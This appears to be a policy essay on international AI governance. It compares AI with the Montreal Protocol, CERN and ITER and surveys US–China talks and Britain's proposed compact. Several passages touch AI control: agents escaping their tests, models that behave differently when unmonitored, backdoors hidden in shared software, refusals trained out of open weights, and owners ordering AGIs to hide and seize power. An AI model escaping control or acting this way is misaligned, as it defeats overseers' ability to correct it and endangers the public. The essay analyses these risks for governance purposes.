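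So the treaty mostly made companies finish work they already knew how to start. Some AI safety work is similar, and a binding limit would, for example, give companies a strong reason to use security methods that already exist. Aligning a superintelligence is different, because nobody has the equivalent of a promising molecule on paper. Companies would also find it harder to know when they had succeeded. A chemist can test whether a refrigerant cools a fridge and how long it lasts in the air, but nobody has a comparable test for alignment.

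If chemists failed to find a substitute, the Montreal Protocol's members could also simply allow a small exception, as they did for CFCs in asthma inhalers. An exception for one unaligned superintelligence might be as dangerous as having no treaty.

The Montreal Protocol is better evidence for regulating AI jointly than for building it in a joint laboratory. Governments limited CFCs for everyone, and competing companies, not a joint laboratory, found the substitutes. The protocol is also evidence for a halt, under which companies would have to look for safer ways to provide what people want from AI, so Yudkowsky and Soares could cite it too.

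### Failures that people can repair

| | Unsolved at the start | What cooperation added | What failure would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CERN** | Engineering details of larger accelerators | Money, staff and shared equipment | Money and years of research |
| **Intelsat** | How to share costs and control | A worldwide network and rules for owning it | Lost satellites and slower communications |
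| **ITER** | How to make a plasma that mostly heats itself | Shared costs and results, but also delay | Tens of billions of euros and decades of work |
| **Montreal Protocol** | Safe substitutes for every use of CFCs | Common limits and a market for substitutes | Millions of extra cancers, and damage lasting decades |

In each case, people could learn from their mistakes. Nine days after CERN switched on its largest accelerator in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection let helium escape and damaged more than 50 magnets. Engineers repaired the machine and restarted it 14 months later. ITER's engineers found cracks in cooling pipes and replaced them. The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, so its members tightened them. Some of the replacement refrigerants turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to reduce those too.

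Yudkowsky and Soares fear a failure that leaves nobody to fix it. Losing the chance to try again matters a great deal, even if the engineers are just as skilled. Suppose a team has a 30% chance of getting a machine right on each independent attempt. Over ten attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the first failure ends everything, its chance is 30%.

CERN's physicists once had to rule out a failure of that kind. Before the accelerator started in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists replied that cosmic rays had struck the Earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it. There is no similar evidence from nature about whether superintelligence is safe.

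The best reply is that AI developers do get many attempts, because they can learn from weaker systems. The AI agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 caused limited damage, and their developers can still fix the faults. Fusion researchers similarly built larger and larger machines, and used the results to predict how much better the next one would hold its heat.

How much fixing weaker systems helps depends on whether they have the same faults as stronger ones. Suppose an untested superintelligence would have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each round of fixing weaker systems removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Ten rounds would reduce the risk to about 10%. But if half of the original risk comes from faults that appear only in a superintelligence, the same ten rounds would leave the total at about 50%. These numbers are only illustrative, but two people with different estimates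 of that share could watch the same AI systems improve and still disagree about building the next one.

Lessons from smaller fusion machines carried over to ITER, though not completely. Researchers learned a great deal from the early machines, but they also found unexpected plasma instabilities, and ITER's designers were still adding coils to control some of these effects after a review in 2008. Engineers could recover from these surprises.

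Ozone depletion came with much less warning. Benedick explains that chlorine over Antarctica rose slowly for decades, from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to more than three times that, with no visible effect on ozone. Once chlorine passed about two parts per billion, the ozone began to collapse each spring. American and Japanese satellites missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below what the models predicted.

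CFCs had also passed all the usual industrial safety tests, because nobody had thought to check their effects thirty miles up in the atmosphere. The world could correct the mistake because the damage built up over years and people could stop making the chemicals. A sudden change could surprise the developers of a superintelligence just as much, and the system might be able to stop them from correcting it.

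## Joint safety research and what governments have agreed

Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs in a scientific journal, so any government or company could check it. Alignment researchers also publish much of their work. Sharing this research should be the least controversial form of cooperation, because it directly addresses the unsolved problem of alignment and doesn't require anyone to stop building AI. But some safety research also helps rivals build more powerful AI, and some involves military secrets.

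### What rivals can share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider four ways that joint safety research could go wrong. It might make AI more capable everywhere, or help one rival catch up with another. It might expose secrets, for example if researchers had to study a country's computer networks to learn what an AI hacker could do to them. A partner might abuse its access, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

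They then look for these dangers in four areas of research:

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Suitability for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a site's hardware and security, or a partner builds in a way to cheat | Better |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States push for rules that favour their own companies | Better |
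| Infrastructure | Sharing testing software or a computing cluster | A partner uses it to build more capable AI, or tampers with it | Worse |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help with hacking or weapons | The tests reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of a model | Worse |

Verification is well suited to international cooperation because it usually confirms a claim that someone has already made, rather than discovering anything new. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with cameras and other sensors of a fixed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much the others would see. A device that reported only the size of a training run, and nothing about the model, would work similarly. A country that helped design the device could secretly build in a way to fool it, so Bucknall and colleagues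 suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

Protocols are fairly safe to share because they mostly record what everyone already knows. They can still be useful. For instance, two governments that promise to warn each other about AI incidents need to agree on what counts as an incident.

Sharing evaluations with rivals carries risks. To find out the worst a model can do, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and the techniques they use can also make the model more useful. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to develop that skill in a model measure their progress. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could more safely share tests for problems such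 as false or biased answers.

Tests of whether a model misbehaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it are probably somewhere in between. No government wants its own AI to do that, so both sides would benefit from a better test. But testing each other's best models would require giving each other access to them.

### When safety makes AI more capable

A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. The method makes models better at doing what people want and helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a case where improving safety also improves performance.

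Their four areas do not include methods for training a model to be aligned. By their criteria, many of these methods would be hard to share, because the same methods could also make a model a better weapon.

So the research that rivals can share most easily is mostly about checking what people do. It would be very useful for enforcing a limit or a halt, but much less useful for reducing the remaining technical risk.

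A government might still share some alignment methods with a rival if it feared an accident there more than the rival's progress. Bucknall and colleagues suggest this could apply to techniques that reliably stop an AI from copying or improving itself without permission. Scientists also cooperate far more than their governments do. China overtook Britain in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner in AI safety, although most American work on the subject has no foreign co-author.

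Many of these scientists meet at an annual conference in Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is the report of the first one. In it, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research that developers would gain by sharing even with competitors. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus working together on aviation safety. Their first example is risk thresholds, the agreed levels of danger at which a developer must act.

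The second conference, in May 2026, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Its contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed on a long list of problems to work on. To reduce the risk of losing control of AI, they want tests that still work when a model detects the test, and ways to check the AIs that companies now use to supervise other AIs. They also want hardware that lets a company or a state prove it is keeping a promise without revealing its trade secrets.

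The 2026 document says that agreeing on research priorities, and sharing much of what researchers learn, does little or no harm to anyone's competitive position. That is surely true of sharing a list of problems, but less obviously true of sharing solutions, particularly if one of them also made the best model much more useful. The comparison with aircraft is also a little too reassuring, because Boeing and Airbus are improving machines that engineers already know how to make very safe.

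### Is research or enforcement scarcer?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long wanted scientists to take the final steps toward AGI together. At Davos in January 2026, he said he sometimes talked about "an international CERN equivalent for AI", where the world's best researchers would do this work rigorously, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. When an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other leading company agreed to one, he said, "I think so."

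*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post, reproduces these remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. Wright points out that the promise was easy to make because nobody expects every competitor to agree soon. Hassabis said that a pause would be no use unless the whole world accepted at least minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment."

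The essayist who calls a CERN for AI a distraction argues that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, so another research centre would change little. The essayist wants governments to agree first on red lines, which are things that no developer may do or allow its AI to do, and then to set up an inspectorate modelled on the IAEA.

This already has some support. In 2024, leading AI companies voluntarily promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. At a summit in India in 2026, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both called for a body like the IAEA, while Amodei called for red lines with enforcement. Semafor's review of Plan A also raises the concern that global leaders may lack the courage and political will to act.

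The essayist argues that governments usually agree on rules first and build the institution afterwards. The Montreal Protocol fits this pattern better than the essayist's example of nuclear control, where the IAEA began 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. Governments could probably start with either the rules or the inspectors, as long as they ended up with both.

If the missing piece is enforcement, states don't need to wait for a solution to alignment. They could forbid companies to release a model that gives real help with biological weapons, because testers can check what a model can do without knowing its goals. A red line against AI that escapes human control is harder to enforce by testing, so states might limit the size of training runs instead.

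If the main obstacle is a lack of research, alignment has to be solved before the final steps to AGI, and Hassabis's proposed laboratory would be a good place to do it. But the laboratory could work without competitors close behind only after a worldwide agreement, so a lack of political will would hold up his plan before it could contribute much research.

Whether safety methods or enforcement is scarcer may depend on the danger. Suppose known methods would prevent 90% of some kind of harm, but developers use them only 30% of the time. The methods then prevent 27% of the harm. Making them perfect would raise this only to 30%, while getting everyone to use them as they are would raise it to 90%. If known methods would instead prevent only 10% of the harm, 90% would remain even if everyone used them. Enforcement could then prevent more only by stopping developers from building the dangerous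 system at all.

Many of today's harms seem to persist because companies don't use safety methods that already exist. The 2026 Singapore document says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless companies have stronger reasons to use them. For sexual images of children, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards.

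Superintelligence looks more like the second case. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter that Britain's AI Security Institute sent to the prime minister on 29 November. The institute wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. It also knew of no reliable evidence that current techniques would make more capable systems safe. The essayist is probably right about most of the harm AI does now, but an inspectorate couldn't make developers use an alignment method that nobody has.

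### What exists in December 2026

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which governments endorse the same goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Most of what governments have agreed on about AI is coordination.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | The United States, Britain, Japan and others, but not China | Testing |
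| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Open to all UN members | Reviewing evidence and talking |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The United States and China | Talking and warnings, with an exchange of testing methods planned |
| US–China understanding on military AI | The United States and China | Limiting how armed forces use AI |
| Manchester Compact | Britain has proposed it to the G20 | Human control, disclosure and testing, if members agree |
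| Global AI cooperation organisation | China has proposed it | Only talking so far |

None of these would have countries build advanced AI together, and none limits how capable AI may become.

AI safety institutes do the most practical work. Ten governments, counting the European Union as one, launched a network of these institutes in November 2024. Its members ran a joint pilot test using software written by the British institute and a Singaporean foundation. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. This is real collaboration, but it is between friendly governments, and the institutes can't forbid anyone to train a model.

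In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created an expert panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military AI. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence on AI each year without recommending policies. The dialogue is a meeting of governments and others, and the Assembly scheduled the first one for Geneva in July 2026. A trusted summary of the evidence could help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, which they would need to do before accepting expensive limits.

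#### The United States and China

Talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, went further in 2026 than before, though previous progress had been limited. Their governments held a formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, their presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, officials talked about "standard guardrails" for AI. The Next Web reported that the two governments had not publicly agreed on what the guardrails would cover, and that the meeting produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

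China and the United States were more specific when President Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to use "Super Intelligence" as a term for AI in general, though Xinhua still uses "AI". So despite its name, the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the usual sense.

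Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. A shared protocol could settle both questions. An early warning could save lives if, say, an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and started breaking into computers in the other. But the two governments would use the channel only after something had gone wrong.

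Before the next summit, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, also says that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

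After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but he did not explain what it meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports his remarks and the two leaders' agreement on minimum guardrails. The next day, Bessent described one of these guardrails, saying the two presidents had agreed that AI must not launch major military operations without a human involved, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

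This promise fits the most modest version of "alignment must come first", that people should not give AI real power until they can trust it. Governments can make the promise without knowing anything about alignment. But it would be hard to check, and "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to pressing a button when the AI recommends one.

The promise also does not slow the race. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

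China's leaders talk more readily about international rules. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, reports that Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could work together to prevent AI misuse. Premier Li Qiang has said that AI development needs a red line that nobody may cross. China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in 2025, and its top diplomat said in 2026 that Beijing was speeding up efforts to found it.

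Self-interest probably explains some of this. According to a contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Chinese officials worry that American companies will build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That gives China a reason to support common rules on misuse and cyberattacks. But the contributor says Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so it will probably push for both guardrails and faster development. The United States is doing much the same.

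#### Britain's proposed compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach further than the network of institutes. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
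- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before passing its own AI law. If the talks took a long time, Britain could have neither an agreement nor a law for some time.

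Governments could act on the second and third aims now, because they require only honesty and access. The first aim is close to a definition of alignment and control, and Burnham's institute had told him a day earlier that nobody knows how to guarantee it. If G20 members made it a binding condition for training more capable models, and took it literally, they would be agreeing to halt that training. Burnham has not asked for a halt, so the compact will probably treat the first aim as a goal and let companies keep building while researchers look for a way to meet it.

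## What states must agree on even if alignment is solved

The first aim of Burnham's compact is to make AI do what people want. If researchers found a cheap, reliable way to do that, governments would no longer have to fear that an AI would act against its operators. But they would still disagree about who should operate it, because people want different things.

### Obedience and good conduct

A perfectly aligned AI would pursue whatever goals its overseers intended, so it might help them cure cancer or rig an election. An AI with good conduct would also treat people well even if they had no say over it, so it would refuse to rig the election.

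Developers will probably try for obedience first. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that with an obedient AI, developers don't have to specify human values precisely and can use the AI's help to keep it aligned as it gets smarter. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* is less optimistic that obedience will be easy, but more confident that developers will aim for it.

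Today's models refuse some orders, but their developers choose which ones. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, that society is handing more and more decisions to AIs, and that a handful of companies decide how those AIs use their discretion. He agreed that only a few people within those companies are responsible for this.

A post on the AI Futures Project's blog described a future in which the AIs worked as intended and a single person commanded them. A reader wondered whether it would be simpler to align a superintelligence to one person than to a complicated idea like "western liberal democracy". The reply was that it matters a great deal whom the AI serves.

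Good intentions might not be enough either. One essayist imagines a company that asks its obedient AGI to develop vaccines. It does, but health authorities are slow to use them, so the company tells the AGI to pressure officials. The company then decides that poverty is the real cause of bad health and starts backing candidates for office. Although each step seems kind, the company ends up remaking much of the world without asking anyone.

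### Many owners of obedient AIs

An alignment researcher argued on an internet forum that people could solve alignment and die anyway. The argument assumes that the first AGIs will obey whoever runs them and will improve over months or years rather than overnight. The first owner then couldn't easily stop everyone else from building one. It would have to sabotage rival projects and watch the whole world for new ones. That could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

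AGIs that can improve themselves would therefore spread. Eventually, someone would tell one to hide, build its own factories, make itself smarter and take over. The researcher thinks whoever did this first would probably win, so even owners who preferred peace would be tempted to act early.

The risk rises with the number of owners. If each owner had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving such an order, the chance that at least one would do so within 20 years would be about 10% with five owners and 63% with fifty.

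The researcher compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. That fits owners who would rather rule the world than share it, but many might strike only out of fear. Suppose an owner values a shared peace at 1, ruling alone at 0.7 and being conquered at 0, and a first strike works 90% of the time. Striking is then worth 0.63, so it makes sense only if the owner sees more than a 37% chance that someone else will strike first. Inspections and regular contact could keep that estimate well below 37%. They would do much less to restrain an owner who valued ruling at 1.2, because striking would be worth 1.08, more than peace.

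One reader objected that if a first strike is so powerful, the first owner could use it early to stop the spread of AGI, and if it isn't that powerful, a later attacker couldn't win with it either. Another answered that a strike might work but be bloody, so people would delay it until it had become even bloodier. That is possible, but it requires a strike to be both strong enough to win and bloody enough to deter the first owner. A third reader doubted that attackers have such an advantage in most fields, with biological weapons the most likely exception.

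Others expected the AIs themselves to help. Each owner's superhuman AI could warn that treating the situation as winner-takes-all would end in disaster. Such warnings should prevent some wars that start from a miscalculation, but an owner with a good chance of winning might attack anyway.

An owner could also tell the AI to do the right thing, or to serve all of humanity, and could invite others to join. That one order might be enough to make an obedient AI behave well. But the owner would have to be willing to give the order and unable to take it back, and rivals would need some way to check both.

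After the discussion, the researcher concluded that people might survive if a few governments controlled a handful of these systems, though not indefinitely unless the AIs found new ways to coordinate. The researcher's best remaining hope was that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would be alarmed enough to declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits. Those people could then use their obedient AIs to enforce the moratorium and to work on good conduct. Even with alignment solved, this plan depends on an international agreement.

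Competition could also make a technical solution to alignment fail. An alignment method might be reliable only up to some level of capability. If the company that invented the method published it, a competitor could use it on models above that level to win customers.

### MacAskill's case for sharing control

A joint project would reduce the number of owners of advanced AI, possibly to one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen next if alignment worked. The project would have to choose a constitution for its AI, a document that sets out how the AI should behave. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's board the final say whenever the constitution is unclear or needs changing. If the AI then quickly became superintelligent, the board could become something like a world government.

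Even if alignment is solved, it would matter a great deal who sat on the board overseeing the AI. If a company built it, the chief executive might outwit the directors or just ignore them. If one government built it, a president might do the same to the courts. Leaders who want to seize power normally need soldiers and officials to go along with them, and some may refuse, but obedient AIs would not refuse. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, describes possibilities that include a head of state whose AIs are loyal only to that person, a small group with exclusive access to the best AI, and a company that gives its AI a secret loyalty.

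MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies is safer because each member fears losing power to the others and will demand checks. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical one is much safer than one picked at random. If each leader independently had a 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, the chance that five or more of nine did would be about 0.1%. But their ambitions probably wouldn't be independent, since political movements spread across borders. The partners could also check only those decisions that need their consent, and under MacAskill's rules most decisions don't.

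Forethought argues that a coalition captures most of the benefit of including the whole world. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people by 100 million, while expanding from there to all eight billion multiplies it by only 80. Comparing these ratios is a reasonable way to judge how many moral views the project would consider, since views overlap, but a poor way to judge whose interests it would protect, because the second step adds nearly eight billion people.

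MacAskill himself worries that a monopoly could concentrate and abuse power more than well-regulated private companies would. A government can monitor a company and take it over if it becomes too powerful. Other countries can pressure a single government by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, but this would be harder to do to a coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain. So a joint project might be less likely than a national one to produce a dictator among its members, but harder for everyone outside it to resist. This is one reason Forethought wants outsiders to get large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

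### What the members would have to settle

Suppose the president of a member country loses an election, declares an emergency and asks the project's AI to run the police. The members should have decided in advance whether a president can give the AI orders at all, whether it should refuse this one, and whether anyone can change that answer during the crisis.

Requiring the AI to obey the law would not be enough, because the members have different laws, and a president with a loyal parliament could change them before using the AI. The members would probably need a short list of things the AI refuses to do for anyone, such as helping to overthrow an elected government or falsify votes. They would also have to agree on less clear cases. For example, a government might ask the AI to look for weaknesses in a rival's power grid and say it only wants to know what an attacker could do.

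Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a supermajority would have to approve the limits on the AI's constitution, and those limits should stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But his list of major decisions doesn't include who may give the AI everyday orders. Unless the members settled that in the constitution, the United States could presumably decide it alone, and the constitution would allow most uses of power.

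The members would also need to control the model itself. Developers can currently train away an open model's refusals without making it much less capable, so refusals offer little protection against someone who has the weights and can retrain them.

Solving alignment could make agreement between states easier. In *AI character is a big deal*, MacAskill and Davidson compare two worlds. In one, a country threatens to attack its rival's datacentres. In the other, both countries' AIs follow a constitution that the two governments negotiated and can verify, including limits on interfering abroad, so the weaker government is reassured that the stronger one won't depose it. Today no inspector could confirm that a model would keep to such a constitution when unobserved. A good enough science of alignment might make that possible, but only if the rival could check the result for itself, because a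 company could be certain that its AI is obedient without anyone else knowing whom it obeys.

### A vote, a veto or many different AIs

States could choose the AI's goals by supermajority, as MacAskill proposes, or require every member to agree. One essayist suggests a council, including the United States and China, that could use a shared AGI only for purposes all its members accepted. Each member would hold part of a secret key, so the AGI would go unused when they disagreed. The council would probably approve cancer research and block most military uses.

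The third possibility is to let countries and companies align their AIs differently, as Plan A does. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that nobody would impose a single alignment plan on every company. Regulators would ban only the most dangerous practices, and there would be many AIs with different values. According to *Introducing Plan A*, each country would probably give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would settle conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining".

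| How states choose the AI's goals | What it prevents | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority vote | One member rewriting the goals alone | A bloc imposes its goals on the other members and on outsiders |
| Unanimity | Any change that a member opposes | One member blocks an urgent correction, or demands a price for agreeing |
| Different goals above a common minimum | One set of values for everybody | The AIs' owners come into conflict, or the strongest get their way |

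The choice between a vote and a veto depends on whether states are more afraid of harmful changes or of being unable to make good ones. Suppose there are nine members, and each independently has an 80% chance of supporting a sensible correction. The correction would pass 91% of the time if it needed six votes, but only 13% of the time if every member had a veto. A harmful change that each member had a 30% chance of supporting would pass about 2.5% of the time under the six-vote rule and almost never under the veto.

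States could require unanimity to remove a refusal that protects members from one another, and a smaller majority to correct a fault. A bloc could abuse the easier rule by calling an inconvenient refusal a fault, so the treaty would need an independent body to decide which rule applied.

Plan A avoids much of this by having no single AI to fight over. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the plan's main protections against concentrated power are to have several companies in several countries at a similar level, and to publish how they train their AIs. Outsiders could then check the training process for signs that a president had secretly ordered a company to make its AI loyal to him in a constitutional crisis. Kokotajlo says this would not be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator.

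Krier objects that the worst abuses of the past came mostly from states, and that the plan would give states new tools for control. Its proponents reply that an American president can already commandeer AI companies, and that the plan would at least let the public and other governments see what was happening. This openness would help most in countries where people can act on what they see.

Plan A also needs some rules that apply to everyone, but it has no formal procedure for making them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a training method would be banned if most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe. The essay argues that agreements between states are supposed to replace this kind of contest with something more predictable. It also suggests that probably no procedure would suit both the United States and China, since neither would want to give other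 countries the deciding vote. A Plan A co-author replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that the plan improves on the present situation even without one.

A commenter on that essay raised a more worrying possibility. The people carrying out any plan to spread power widely could, once they had that power, agree among themselves to keep it and leave the rest of the plan unchanged. The commenter was very pessimistic that voters would be alert enough to prevent this.

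Letting people live by different values raises the question of what nobody may do. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, some people defended a live-and-let-live arrangement with a few common rules, such as no slavery and no torture. They argued that such arrangements had ended many religious wars, and that the alternative was an all-out fight over whose values would win. Others replied that such rules are hard to define and would not prevent every serious harm. For example, people might tell their obedient AIs to keep them faithful to a religion or ideology forever, and then feel pressured to prove their loyalty by doing the same to their communities.

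### When to make the agreement

States have reason to settle these questions before alignment is solved, rather than wait and ask an aligned AI for advice. People would have good reason to distrust a constitution written by one side's AI, and the side that owned the AI might no longer need anyone else's consent. Forethought does want the first arrangement to be temporary, partly because people would design a better permanent one after more thought and with AI's help.

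States are more likely to agree on fair terms before alignment is solved. While several countries think they might lose the race, each has a reason to support rules that protect the losers. Members of a joint project should therefore agree on whom the system will serve before they have an alignment method, even though they may need that method to build the system safely.
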